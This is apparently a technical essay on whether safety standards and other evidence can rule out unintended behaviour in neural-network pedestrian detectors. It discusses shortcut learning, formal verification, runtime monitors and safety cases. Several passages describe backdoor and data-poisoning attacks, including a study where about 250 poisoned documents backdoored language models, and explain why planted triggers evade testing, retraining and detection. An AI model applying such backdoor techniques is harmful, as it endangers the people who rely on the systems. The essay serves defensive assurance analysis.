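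Average accuracy can obscure a drop on one type of sign. In one version, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, so a buyer who set a requirement for each type of sign might have rejected that network. The other two networks would have been much harder to reject.

For emergency braking, the worrying case is what *ODPure* (2026) calls object disappearance, in which the trigger stops the network from drawing a box around something that is there. *BadDet+* (2026) describes earlier work on person detection that used a particular T-shirt as the trigger. It also reports that triggers digitally edited into images often work poorly in the physical world, where angle and light change. Success in a digital test therefore overstates the danger on the road, though researchers have found ways to narrow the gap between digital and physical results.

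An attacker may need few examples to poison a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to make every size of model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, although the largest had more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those documents were 0.00016% of the training text. The result doesn't show that 250 images would do the same to a pedestrian detector, but it undermines the idea that a huge training set dilutes the poison until it is harmless.

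### A trigger in one of 100 million images

Suppose that some natural pattern, such as an unusual coat, makes the detector miss its wearer, and that it appears in 1 of every 10⁸ images. The developer tests 10⁷ independent images. The probability that at least one contains the pattern is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^10,000,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095

So the test set has roughly a 10% chance of containing the trigger. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300 million images, by the rule of three, which is also used to set the length of road tests.

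Testers may not notice the trigger even if the test set includes it. If each image shows one pedestrian and the detector misses 1 in 1,000, the testers already have about 10,000 misses to explain. The person in the unusual coat adds one more, and nothing marks it as a different kind of failure.

A natural trigger this rare may be tolerable. If a million cars each meet ten pedestrians a day, the trigger will appear about once every ten days across the fleet, and in most of those encounters the driver will brake anyway. It could still be true that the system's unintended functionality creates no unreasonable risk, although it would be false to claim that the system has none.

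The calculation changes when an attacker chooses the trigger. If the pattern never appears in ordinary traffic, its probability per image is zero, so a test on that traffic will miss it however long the test runs. After release, the attacker can make it appear as often as they like.

### What the undetectability theorem proves

Perhaps a cleverer test could find the trigger without waiting for it to turn up. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that in some settings no practical test can. Let h be a model from an honest trainer and h* a backdoored one. Let A be any test that examines a model and answers yes or no. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every A that runs in polynomial time,

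|P(A(h) = yes) − P(A(h*) = yes)| is negligible

A test runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, which is the usual definition of a feasible computation. A difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any such power as the size grows. The test is therefore almost equally likely to return yes for either model.

How much is proved depends on what A can see. In the black-box setting, A can only submit inputs and read outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a dishonest trainer can then backdoor any model, assuming that secure digital signatures exist. A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, A cannot feasibly find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.

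This result covers every test that runs the detector and looks at its boxes, including any feasible amount of failure-free driving. Testing alone therefore can't rule out a backdoor when the buyer doesn't trust the trainer. However, the construction needs exact control of the input. That is easy with a loan application, the example Goldwasser and colleagues use, but probably very hard with a sticker in front of a moving camera.

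In the white-box setting, A also receives the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The proofs for this setting are narrower, covering only the random Fourier features method and networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLU neurons. They also assume that certain lattice and graph problems are hard to solve. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A YOLO detector has many layers and learns the weights in all of them, so neither white-box proof applies to it. It is an open question whether someone with full access can always find a backdoor in such a network.

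*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. To install one, the attacker trains a model on labelled examples of inputs with and without the trigger until it can tell them apart. A defender with equally many labelled examples from the same source can run the same training procedure and get a model that detects the trigger equally well. If the trigger is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way either. Experiments on four language models agreed with the theory.

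The result applies to reconstructing a trigger that the defender has already seen in action. A carmaker with no examples of the trigger has nothing to train on, and Kaneko explicitly distinguishes reconstructing a trigger from detecting that a backdoor exists. Reconstruction is useful after an attack but doesn't help much with approving a detector before release.

For ordinary detectors, finding a backdoor before anyone has used it is hard in practice, but nobody has proved it impossible. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) evaluates a detection method on 288 models, 216 with backdoors and 72 clean. The triggers vary in pattern, size and position, but all come from a range that the researchers set in advance. Success on these models is evidence about triggers in that range, but an attacker can choose one outside it.

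No theorem guarantees that shortcuts are similarly hard to detect. Anyone who already suspects that the system relies on the stripes can check in an afternoon by testing it on a few hundred pictures with the stripes erased.

### Which required checks would find them?

The table goes through the main checks in ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for a detector with the zebra-crossing shortcut and for one with a planted trigger.

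| Check | Zebra-crossing shortcut | Planted trigger |
|---|---|---|
| **ISO 26262** | | |
| Requirements tracing | No, since nobody can link weights to requirements | No, for the same reason |
| Inspection and static analysis | No, the code is correct | Only if the tampering left traces in code that reviewers see |
| Structural coverage of the code | No, one image runs nearly all of it | No |
| Fault injection | No, it tests damaged networks | No |
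| Back-to-back testing | No, both copies have the same weights | Only if somebody changed one copy |
| Requirements-based testing | Yes, if testers score people away from crossings separately | Only if a test image contains the trigger |
| **ISO 21448** | | |
| Search for triggering conditions | Yes, if an analyst thinks of missing stripes | Very unlikely, since almost any pattern could be the trigger |
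| Statistical road testing | It may reveal the misses but not their cause | Almost never |
| Field monitoring | Possibly, after the car has missed people | Possibly, after an attack |

The shortcut can pass all of these checks, but it might not. Two of them would find it if one person asked the right question, and the data analysis in ISO/PAS 8800 makes it more likely that someone will. The checks would find the planted trigger only by luck or if the attacker was careless.

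Neuron coverage, which ISO 26262 doesn't require, looks more promising for backdoors than for shortcuts. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in one of their traffic-sign networks that became active only when the trigger was present. If no test included the trigger, a coverage tool would list those neurons as never activated, much as it lists the test-track routine in the braking code. But networks without backdoors can also have many neurons that no test activates, as Pei and colleagues' digit networks did, so an engineer couldn't tell from the list which neurons, if any, belonged to a backdoor.

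Checking the training labels could catch some poisoning. In Radlak and colleagues' procedure, a third labeller labels a random 10% of the images. If an attacker slipped 250 altered images into a set of 10 million, that labeller would see about 25 of them. A pedestrian without a box would stand out, though it might be mistaken for an ordinary labelling error. The check fails if the altered images are labelled correctly, and *CIS-BA* (2025) mentions object disappearance attacks that need no wrong labels. It also fails if the supplier trains on images that the carmaker never receives.

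### Does the problem belong to cybersecurity?

A defender of the two safety standards can fairly argue that missing a backdoor is not a failure of ISO 26262, because neither standard was meant to catch attackers. ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles, covers that threat. It requires developers to analyse threats, agree on security responsibilities with their suppliers and monitor for vulnerabilities after release.

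The reply is right about responsibility, but the argument from compliance still fails. The argument concludes that the detector has no unintended functionality, and a backdoor is functionality the carmaker didn't intend, whoever put it there. The developer must either limit the conclusion to behaviour that nobody planted, or add a premise that nobody tampered with the data, the training or the weights. The reply also doesn't address shortcuts, which a detector can learn without an attacker.

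The boundary is also unclear. If the trigger is a T-shirt that anyone can buy, somebody may wear it while crossing the road without knowing its effect. Nobody is attacking the system at that moment, so the shirt looks much like any other triggering condition under ISO 21448.

How well cybersecurity work supports the extra premise depends on who trained the network. A carmaker that collects its own images, controls access to them and trains the detector on its own computers can give good reasons to believe nobody interfered. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that if the carmaker hires an outside firm only for computing power, it could supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the firm ran the agreed procedure. They admit that such proofs still take a lot of computation and don't work when the firm also provides the expertise and decides how to train the network.

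Pretrained models are the weakest point. Developers often download a network that someone else trained for a similar task and continue training it on their own images, as in Hawkins's traffic-sign example. A digital signature proves that the file is the one its publisher released, but it doesn't show what the publisher, or anyone who contributed training data, put into it.

Further training may not remove a backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American traffic signs and retrained its final layers to recognise Swedish ones. On clean images the result was 74.9% accurate, compared with 72.7% for a network that started from weights without a backdoor, so a buyer who chose by test score would have picked the backdoored one. With the trigger present, its accuracy fell to 61.6%, compared with 70.2% for the other network. Souly and colleagues found that continued training on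 clean text slowly weakened a backdoor in a language model, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues show that their signature-based backdoors can survive further training intact.

A system can also inherit shortcuts from a pretrained model. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) found that networks pretrained without labels can respond strongly to people in a picture and hardly at all to the fish they are holding. A fish classifier built on such a network is then prone to rely on other things that appear alongside fish. *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that, in medicine, shortcuts in one pretrained model can spread to many tasks.

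A carmaker that starts from downloaded weights therefore needs evidence about how the original developers collected their data and trained the network. The publisher may be unable or unwilling to provide it. Training from scratch avoids inherited behaviour, but it takes far more images and computing time, and the new network can still learn to detect the stripes.

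## Which other evidence can rule out unintended behaviour?

A carmaker that can't establish where its detector's weights came from can still analyse the weights or limit what the car does with the network's output. It can analyse the weights using formal verification, which means proving mathematically what a network can do, or tools that explain the network's answers. Monitors and independent checkers contain unintended behaviour without removing it.

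### A proof for every input in a region

A verifier is a program that attempts a proof. It takes a property of the form

for every input x in region X, the output f(x) lies in Y

In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) call a set of inputs X the precondition and a set of outputs Y the postcondition. The verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lies outside Y. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every input in X.

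The four-neuron network that passed its tests with full neuron coverage is small enough to verify by hand. It should output max(0, x). Suppose the property is that its error is at most 0.5 for every x from −1 to 6. Once the verifier fixes which neurons are on, the output is a straight line and the largest error is easy to find:

| Neurons on | Inputs | Output | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
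| h1 | 0 to 3 | x | 0 |
| h1, h2 | 3 to 4 | 9 − 2x | 3, at x = 4 |
| h1, h2, h3 | 4 to 5 | 4x − 15 | 3, at x = 4 |
| All four | 5 to 6 | x | 0 |

The other 11 combinations can't occur. The verifier returns x = 4 as a counterexample, which is the fault that all three tests missed.

Larger networks have far too many combinations for this. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) points out that everything in such a network except its ReLU functions is linear and easy for standard solvers to handle.

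Bounding methods avoid most of the cases by computing the range of each neuron from the ranges of the neurons before it. For x between 5 and 6, h1 lies between 5 and 6, h2 between 2 and 3, h3 between 1 and 2, and h4 between 0 and 1. The worst combinations of these values put the output between −1 and 12, although its true range is 5 to 6. The bounds are loose because no single x produces either combination.

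Better methods pass on formulas in x instead of numbers. All four neurons are on throughout this region, so their formulas add up to exactly x, and the bounds become 5 and 6. If a neuron can be on or off within the region, the method encloses its output between two straight lines, which makes the bounds somewhat looser. When the bounds are too loose to settle whether the property holds, the verifier splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately.

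### From collision avoidance to photographs

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues applied formal verification to prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each of the 45 networks had 300 ReLU neurons and took five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft. Each network scored five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side.

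In principle, 300 neurons that can each be "on" or "off" allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. The Reluplex solver starts with values that may violate the ReLU rule at some neurons and repairs them one at a time. It splits a neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing it repeatedly. Splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to settle the rest.

Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. They proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain encounters where the other aircraft is directly ahead, and this held for all 42 networks they tested. Another property failed, and the counterexample revealed a disagreement with the lookup table the networks were meant to replace. A third failed on 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so a counterexample can also mean that the property was wrong. One property took about 110 hours to prove on 41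 networks, and the solver ran out of time on the other four.

Verifiers have improved enormously since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems with a limit of about two minutes each. The overall winner had these results on ACAS Xu and four sets of image networks:

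| Networks | Properties | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Photograph classifier with 138 million weights | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small YOLO object detector | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Networks that generate and assess images of a vehicle ahead | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

A large number of weights no longer makes a proof impossible, but the properties proved are limited. For the YOLO detector, the property is that at least one box still marks the same object after any sufficiently small change to the pixels. The detector is also simplified, and its images measure only 52 by 52 pixels.

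This kind of property is called local robustness, and a detector with the zebra-crossing shortcut could satisfy it. Changing every pixel slightly leaves the stripes visible, so the detector still marks the person on the crossing. Local robustness also doesn't rule out a backdoor triggered by a sticker, because the sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount.

Training a classifier to be provably robust can also make it less accurate. The competition included classifiers of small photographs in ten classes, trained specifically to make such proofs possible. One, trained for changes of up to 2 of the 255 brightness steps, classified 83.5% of the images correctly, and verifiers could prove robustness for 66.0%. Another of the same design, trained for changes of up to 8 steps, classified 57.2% correctly, and verifiers could prove robustness for 35.5%. A carmaker would have to weigh a gain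 in provable robustness against the pedestrians that a less accurate detector might miss.

Proofs are more useful when the property describes a hazard directly. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* verified networks that advise a car when to change lanes, based on 84 inputs such as the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles. The networks must never advise moving left quickly when another vehicle is there. The developers had checked that the training data contained no such manoeuvre. Yet across five networks of different sizes trained on the same data, the maximum leftward speed advised in that situation ranged from 0.47 to 2.11 metres per second. For the largest network, the verifier couldn't find the maximum, but it proved in about three hours that the speed never exceeds 3 metres per second. Clean training data was evidently not enough to control the behaviour, and verification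 measured how far each network departed from what the developers wanted.

For the competition, the aerospace company Collins contributed three networks that predict how much longer an aircraft part will last. Collins describes assessing correctness and robustness as a crucial step for "demonstrating the absence of unintended functionalities". Seven tools settled all 62 of its properties, finding counterexamples to 17. Such an assessment can't demonstrate that absence by itself, because a proof excludes only the behaviours that would violate the stated property, and only for inputs in the stated region.

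A safety case also needs a reason to trust the verifier. In a competition between verifiers, Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported results from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. On a set of 200 image problems, one tool reported proofs for every property, while the winner reported only 123. The set's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that testing on it may not reveal which tools issue false proofs. The competition's organisers want verifiers eventually to produce proofs that other software can check. Until then, a developer can at least run two unrelated verifiers on the same property.

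A proof with a very small margin may also fail to hold for the network in the car, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic but the car's processor rounds after each operation.

### Why a pedestrian is hard to write as a region

A carmaker wants the property "for every image that contains a pedestrian in the car's path, the network draws a box around the pedestrian". Nobody can write down X, the set of such images, because nobody can specify a pedestrian in pixels.

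Verifiers work best on regions called boxes, which set a lowest and a highest value for each pixel. Suppose two photographs show the same street, one with a person on the left and the other with a person on the right. The smallest box containing both photographs lets every pixel take its value from either one, so it also contains the empty street, because each pixel shows plain background in at least one photograph. A good detector would therefore fail a test that requires it to report a pedestrian in every image in the box. To avoid this, each region has to stay close to a single photograph, and even a very large collection of such regions covers hardly any of the images a car's camera could capture.

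Some researchers define the range of inputs to verify by changes in the scene instead of changes in pixel values. In one set of competition problems, the range covers the images a camera would produce if it moved very slightly, for example by a hundredth of a millimetre. The winner proved 93 of 100 properties in this set. Cameras on moving cars do change position, but they move much further than that between frames.

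The last row of the competition table shows a more ambitious approach. A generator network turns five numbers into a camera image of a vehicle ahead. One number is the distance to the vehicle, and the other four vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks the two networks as a single network. The input region is now easy to specify because it is a range for each of the five numbers.

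The same method could generate images of pedestrians, but a proof would cover only the images that the generator can make. If the generator learned from photographs taken mostly at zebra crossings, it would probably put most of its pedestrians there too, and the proof would miss the same streets as the test set.

### Checking every input of a small network

Some learned components have so few possible inputs that developers can test them all. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, do this for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. Each system already has a table of the correct advice for every situation. A full version of such a table would need at least 4 GiB of memory, but a current flight computer may have only 512 MB, so the systems use neural networks to compress the tables.

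A Safety Net combines a network with a small lookup table of its errors:

1. Engineers divide each input into steps. For HCAS, 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 headings make 53,792 grid points per network.
2. They train the network on all the points. Overfitting does no harm, because there are no other inputs to generalise to.
3. They run the trained network on every point and compare its advice with the original table.
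4. They store each point that the network gets wrong, together with the correct advice.
5. In flight, the system rounds the situation to the nearest grid point and looks there for a stored correction. It uses the network only if there is none.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Average share the network gets right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
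| Total size with stored corrections | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

The combined system agrees with the original table at every grid point, and a worse network would only need more stored corrections to do the same. The table specifies the advice for each point, and the system never works with any other input, so it gives no advice that the specification doesn't call for. This is the strongest claim about unintended functionality, and here the evidence supports it.

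The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in the original table, which the Safety Net reproduces. It also doesn't show that rounding is harmless when the true situation lies between two grid points with different advice. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier version that addressed the rounding problem by using formal verifiers to prove agreement over whole boxes between grid values. It needed 304,000 boxes even with both aircraft at fixed speeds and only one value for the time to closest approach.

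Size is the more fundamental limit, because each extra input with ten possible values multiplies the number of points by ten. HCAS keeps both aircraft at a single speed, so speed adds no points. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full range of conditions for ACAS Xu would take about 1.2 billion points per network, and they caution that a production system would be considerably larger than theirs. A colour image of 52 by 52 pixels with 256 levels per value has more than 10^19,500 possible versions. Even if a computer could go through them all, there is no table of which ones show a pedestrian to check the network's answers against.

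### Can an explanation be trusted?

If engineers could see what the detector responds to, they would not have to guess which property to prove. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* proposed that developers trace each neuron to the feature that activates it, instead of tracing code to requirements. A neuron that responds to stripes would then be as suspicious as a line of code without a requirement. In the lane-change study, however, existing tools only partly achieved this tracing.

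Most explanation methods deal with one answer at a time and give each pixel a share of the credit. Integrated gradients, one of the best-known methods, starts from a baseline such as a black image and changes it gradually into the real one. In words, Kwiatkowska and Zhang's definition is

credit for pixel i = (its value in the image − its value in the baseline) × (average effect on the score of raising pixel i slightly, along the way)

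An explanation is faithful if it reflects how the network actually reached its answer. An obvious test is to change the highlighted part and see whether the answer changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted a source tag onto a picture of a car. This test can mislead too. Suppose a detector's score depends on two features, the stripes s and the person p, each 0 when absent and 1 when present:

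score = min(1, s + p)

The detector gives a score of 1 to an image of a person on a crossing, and integrated gradients gives the person and the stripes half the credit each. The explanation is right to give the stripes some credit, because the detector also gives an empty crossing a score of 1, reporting a pedestrian who isn't there. A tester who erases only the stripes would miss this fault, because the score stays at 1, which suggests that the stripes don't matter and that the explanation is wrong. The tester also needs to erase only the person, in a separate image.

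Kwiatkowska and Zhang note that such methods are heuristics and that small changes to the input can undermine their explanations. They also describe explanations with a guarantee, where a solver finds a set of pixels that, if left unchanged, keeps the answer the same however the other pixels vary within set limits.

This would be strong evidence about the zebra-crossing shortcut. If the pixels that show the person are sufficient, and the limits are wide enough for the stripes to disappear, then removing the stripes can't make the network miss that person. If the stripes alone are sufficient, that proves the shortcut. But either result applies to only one photograph, and computing it is a verification problem that gets harder as the limits widen.

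Explanations still have little formal weight in certification. The draft of ISO/PAS 8800 mentioned saliency maps only in an informative annex. Christensen and colleagues base their case for meeting EASA's objectives on exhaustive checking, which does not require understanding individual neurons.

For now, explanations are most useful for suggesting what to test. If they highlight the crossing stripes in a few dozen images, an engineer can collect photographs of people away from crossings and measure how often the system misses them. Even if the explanations look sensible, the system may still rely on a shortcut in images nobody examined.

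### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor checks a system in use and raises an alarm when the network may no longer be reliable. One type compares each image, or the neuron activations it produces, with those from training. It scores how unusual the image is and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

If the monitor flags 1 in 1,000 ordinary frames and the camera takes ten frames a second, it raises a false alarm about every 100 seconds. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar images through.

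Other monitors check the driving conditions. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes one for a self-parking car that brakes when its detector finds an obstacle nearby. The design starts from the hazard of hitting a pedestrian and works back to conditions that could contribute to it, such as fog, poor light and high speed. A Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, combines these conditions with evidence about the data, the model and the testing. As the car drives, the network estimates how likely the detector is to work correctly and how uncertain that estimate is.

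They also refine the limits of safe operation by fitting decision trees, which are sets of if-then rules, to simulated drives. At high speed in heavy rain, one of their example rules accepts fog values up to 2,615 and rejects higher ones. Their table measures fog by visibility in metres, so on that reading the rule rejects the clearer weather. A monitor that learns from data can evidently pick up accidental patterns too, but these rules, unlike a detector's weights, are short enough for a reviewer to notice such patterns.

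Neither type of monitor is likely to catch the zebra-crossing shortcut, because the network can miss a person even when the image looks familiar. A person crossing an ordinary street on a clear day is in good light, and the training data may include many similar streets without people. A small sticker that triggers a backdoor may also leave the rest of the image looking normal.

A monitor's alarm is useful only if the car can respond safely. A self-parking car can slow down or stop. An emergency braking system has perhaps a second and a half before the car hits a pedestrian, which is too late to warn the driver that the detector is unreliable. Monitors work better for conditions that last, such as fog, where the car can warn the driver minutes in advance. They reduce how often the car depends on the network in conditions where it is weak, which supports a claim about risk, but they don't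 remove the unintended behaviour.

### A checker that limits the command

Another way to contain the network is to put a simpler, independent component between it and the brakes. For example, hand-written code could allow full braking only when a radar also detects an object in the car's path. The methods of ISO 26262 work as intended on code this short.

This supports the claim that, for every possible camera image and whatever the network outputs, the car will not brake fully unless the radar detects something ahead. The claim holds even if the network has learned shortcuts or contains a backdoor, and it doesn't require anyone to define a pedestrian. It does require that the radar and the checker work, and that the network has no other path to the brakes.

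The checker is much less help with missed pedestrians. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the network falsely reports a pedestrian once per 1,000 hours and misses 1 pedestrian in 100. The radar also misses 1 in 100, and 1% of the time it reports an object in the path by mistake. If the errors are independent, the results are:

| Rule for full braking | False braking | Missed pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
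| Network alone | Once per 1,000 hours | 1 in 100 |
| Network and radar must agree | Once per 100,000 hours | About 1 in 50 |
| Either one is enough | About 36 seconds in every hour | 1 in 10,000 |

Requiring both sensors to agree before braking makes false braking a hundred times rarer but nearly doubles the misses. Letting either sensor trigger the brakes almost eliminates the misses, but the car would brake falsely so often that it would be undrivable.

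Stopping a false command requires less knowledge than supplying a missed detection. The checker can stop a false command if it detects that there is nothing ahead, and even a radar that can't distinguish a person from a metal drain cover can often do that. Supplying a missed detection requires determining which of the many objects ahead are worth braking for, which is the problem that required a neural network. A Safety Net can correct both kinds of error in its network only because its table already contains the right answer.

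A checker that blocks false commands can also delay correct ones. If it waits for two more frames to confirm a detection, at ten frames a second, a car at 50 km/h travels another 2.8 metres before it brakes. The camera and radar may also be wrong at the same time, for example when a metal sign looks like a person to the camera and produces a strong radar echo. The factor of 100 in the table is therefore a best case, and the developer would need to measure how often both sensors are wrong together.

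A second detector with a different sensor can reduce missed detections if it is good enough for the system to brake on its evidence alone. Its own unintended behaviour then matters too, especially if it is also a neural network.

### The evidence compared

According to a review of certification methods cited by Christensen and colleagues, formal verification, runtime monitoring and architectural constraints each meet only some of the objectives. The table compares the five kinds of evidence against the three things engineers might call unintended.

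| Evidence | Inputs covered | Surplus code | Dangerous behaviour that the specification allows | Learned behaviour that nobody specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification of the network | Every input in a stated region | No, it doesn't cover the program around the network | Only if somebody states the danger as a property | Excludes whatever would violate the stated property |
| Safety Net | Every point of a small grid | No, for the same reason | No, it reproduces errors in the original table | Excludes all of it at the grid points |
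| Interpretability | Usually one image at a time | No | May suggest dangers to test for | May reveal a shortcut but can't show there are no others |
| Runtime monitor | Inputs or conditions that it flags | No | Reduces exposure to it | Reduces exposure if the input looks unfamiliar |
| Independent checker | Every camera image, while the radar and checker work | Blocks a false braking command but can't restore one that the code cancels | Blocks most false braking but not missed detections | Blocks most false braking but not missed detections |

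## How should a safety case use compliance with standards?

A safety case for a learned component has to combine several kinds of evidence because none is enough alone. Engineers often build it from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the detector finds pedestrians within 50 metres". Evidence, such as a test report, establishes facts. An argument is the reasoning that connects evidence or smaller claims to the claim they support. Compliance with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 can be used in more than one part of this structure.

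### Compliance as the reason for the claim

The simplest structure is a condensed form of the argument from compliance. Its main claim, that the pedestrian detector has no unintended functionality, rests on three sub-claims:

- A1. The developer followed both standards. The evidence is the project's documents and an independent assessment.
- A2. The methods in those standards would very probably reveal any behaviour of the detector that no requirement calls for.
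- A3. The developer removed every such behaviour that came to light. The evidence is a list of closed problem reports and repeated tests.

A2 has no evidence beside it because it is a claim about the methods rather than the project, so no project document could support it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (TIGARS), use the term "side claim" for a statement that justifies the step from sub-claims to the claim above them. They admit that outlines often omit side claims to save space, although a real safety case has to state and justify them. Leaving out A2 would make this compliance version look much better than it is.

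It has at least these defeaters:

- The requirements don't settle what a pedestrian is, so nobody can recognise every behaviour that goes beyond them (A2).
- The behaviour is in the weights, which reviewers can't read and code coverage doesn't measure (A2).
- The developer left out or replaced some methods, so "followed" means less than the reader assumes (A1).
- The developer retrained the network after the assessment (A1).
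- A correction removed one behaviour and introduced another (A3).

A reviewer can settle the doubts about A1 by reading the project's justifications and comparing the weights in the car with the weights the assessors saw. Both doubts about A2 apply to the pedestrian detector. Because the claim needs all three sub-claims, it fails however carefully the developer worked, and further compliance can't change that.

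### Compliance as support for the platform

Bloomfield and colleagues divide the claims about a learned component between the algorithm and the platform that runs it. A developer can use the same division to rely on compliance for fewer claims. The main claim also becomes narrower, namely that the detector's errors create no unreasonable risk within the operational design domain. A separate security case covers deliberate attacks.

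| Sub-claim | Main evidence | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| B1. The car runs the trained network correctly on sound hardware | ISO 26262 reviews, code coverage, hardware analysis, back-to-back tests | The car processes camera images differently from the training computers |
| B2. The requirements on the network are strict enough to keep the car safe | Hazard analysis, braking distances, traffic data | They leave out people lying in the road, or allow repeated misses of the same person |
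| B3. The network meets those requirements | Tests on images kept out of training, scores for separate groups, tests with the stripes erased | The test images show few people away from crossings |
| B4. The rest of the car limits the harm from the remaining errors | Tests of the radar check and of the whole car | Camera and radar fail together |
| B5. All of this stays true after release | Field monitoring, new tests after retraining | Nobody records the pedestrians whom the detector missed |

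Compliance with ISO 26262 is the main evidence for B1, and it also supports B4 for the hand-written code. The developer can use ISO 21448 to organise much of the work behind the other sub-claims, but the evidence for them is the results of that work, not compliance with the standard.

A team can investigate most defeaters of this split version. If it doubts B3, for example, it can count the test images without crossings and collect more. Whatever the team does, though, the network might still have a harmful behaviour that nobody thought to test for. Such a behaviour would contradict the claim itself in the compliance version. In the split version, the developer can make this doubt matter less, because road testing limits how often such a behaviour causes trouble in ordinary traffic, and the radar check limits some of the harm.

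### How far can a developer rely on standards?

Carmakers often assure software by following standards, but Bloomfield and colleagues of the TIGARS project write that for components based on machine learning, "it is not possible to rely on standards". They also consider the approach questionable for whole autonomous vehicles, because validated standards and guidance for such new technology were lacking. They therefore prefer to investigate directly whether a system behaves as it should.

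In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning for Highly Automated Driving Functions*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) describe ISO 26262 as defining prerequisites that developers must fulfil to minimise hazards from random hardware faults and systematic failures. Burton later wrote more specifically that the standard's methods for safe software may apply to the platforms that train and run a network, but are poorly suited to preventing or detecting errors caused by limitations in the trained model.

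These positions conflict less than they seem to. Bloomfield and colleagues also value standards for spreading good practice and shared terms. They also found that static analysis could build confidence in the software used for training, though much of that software is written in Python, which lacked suitable tools.

Testing also gives a reason to treat compliance as a prerequisite. A network's test results apply to the car only if the car runs the same network on images produced by a similar lens and similar filters. Road tests of the finished car cover the platform and the network together, so compliance adds nothing for common faults. But road testing would take far too long to find a memory fault that appears once in 10 million hours, and analysis of the hardware is a much better source of evidence for such faults.

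The TIGARS position predates ISO/PAS 8800, so its criticism that guidance is missing is partly out of date. Its criticism that *validated* guidance is missing still holds, because nobody has shown that following ISO/PAS 8800 makes unintended behaviour rare.

### From test results to the road

The step that needs most care in the split version is B3, where the developer infers how the network behaves on the road from how it behaved on a test set. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) describes a 2017 proposal by Burton and others to state the requirements as a contract: the learned component must give certain guarantees whenever certain assumptions hold. In the later notation of Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, with M(i) for the network's output on input i,

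for every input i: if A(i) holds, then G(i, M(i)) holds

For the pedestrian detector, the assumption A might be that the camera is clean and the person is within 50 metres and at least half visible. The guarantee G might be that the network draws a box within half a metre of the person's true position. Under this contract, the network's engineers have to establish the guarantee, and the car's engineers have to establish the assumption and show that the guarantee is strong enough.

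Nobody can check every image, so a probability replaces the absolute statement. The developer wants to infer

if the share of tests passed > threshold, then P(G holds, given that A holds) > target

A high test score doesn't establish this "if … then" by itself. Burton and colleagues mark six points where a safety case needs a separate argument for confidence:

1. The assumptions about the surroundings and the rest of the car are valid.
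2. The guarantees are enough for the whole system to be safe.
3. The training process and the kind of model are suitable.
4. The training data is sufficient.
5. The test data is sufficient.
6. The test results justify the claim about performance.

If the test set has too few people away from crossings to expose the zebra-crossing shortcut, the fifth point fails. The sixth then fails too, because the score no longer predicts how the detector performs on other streets.

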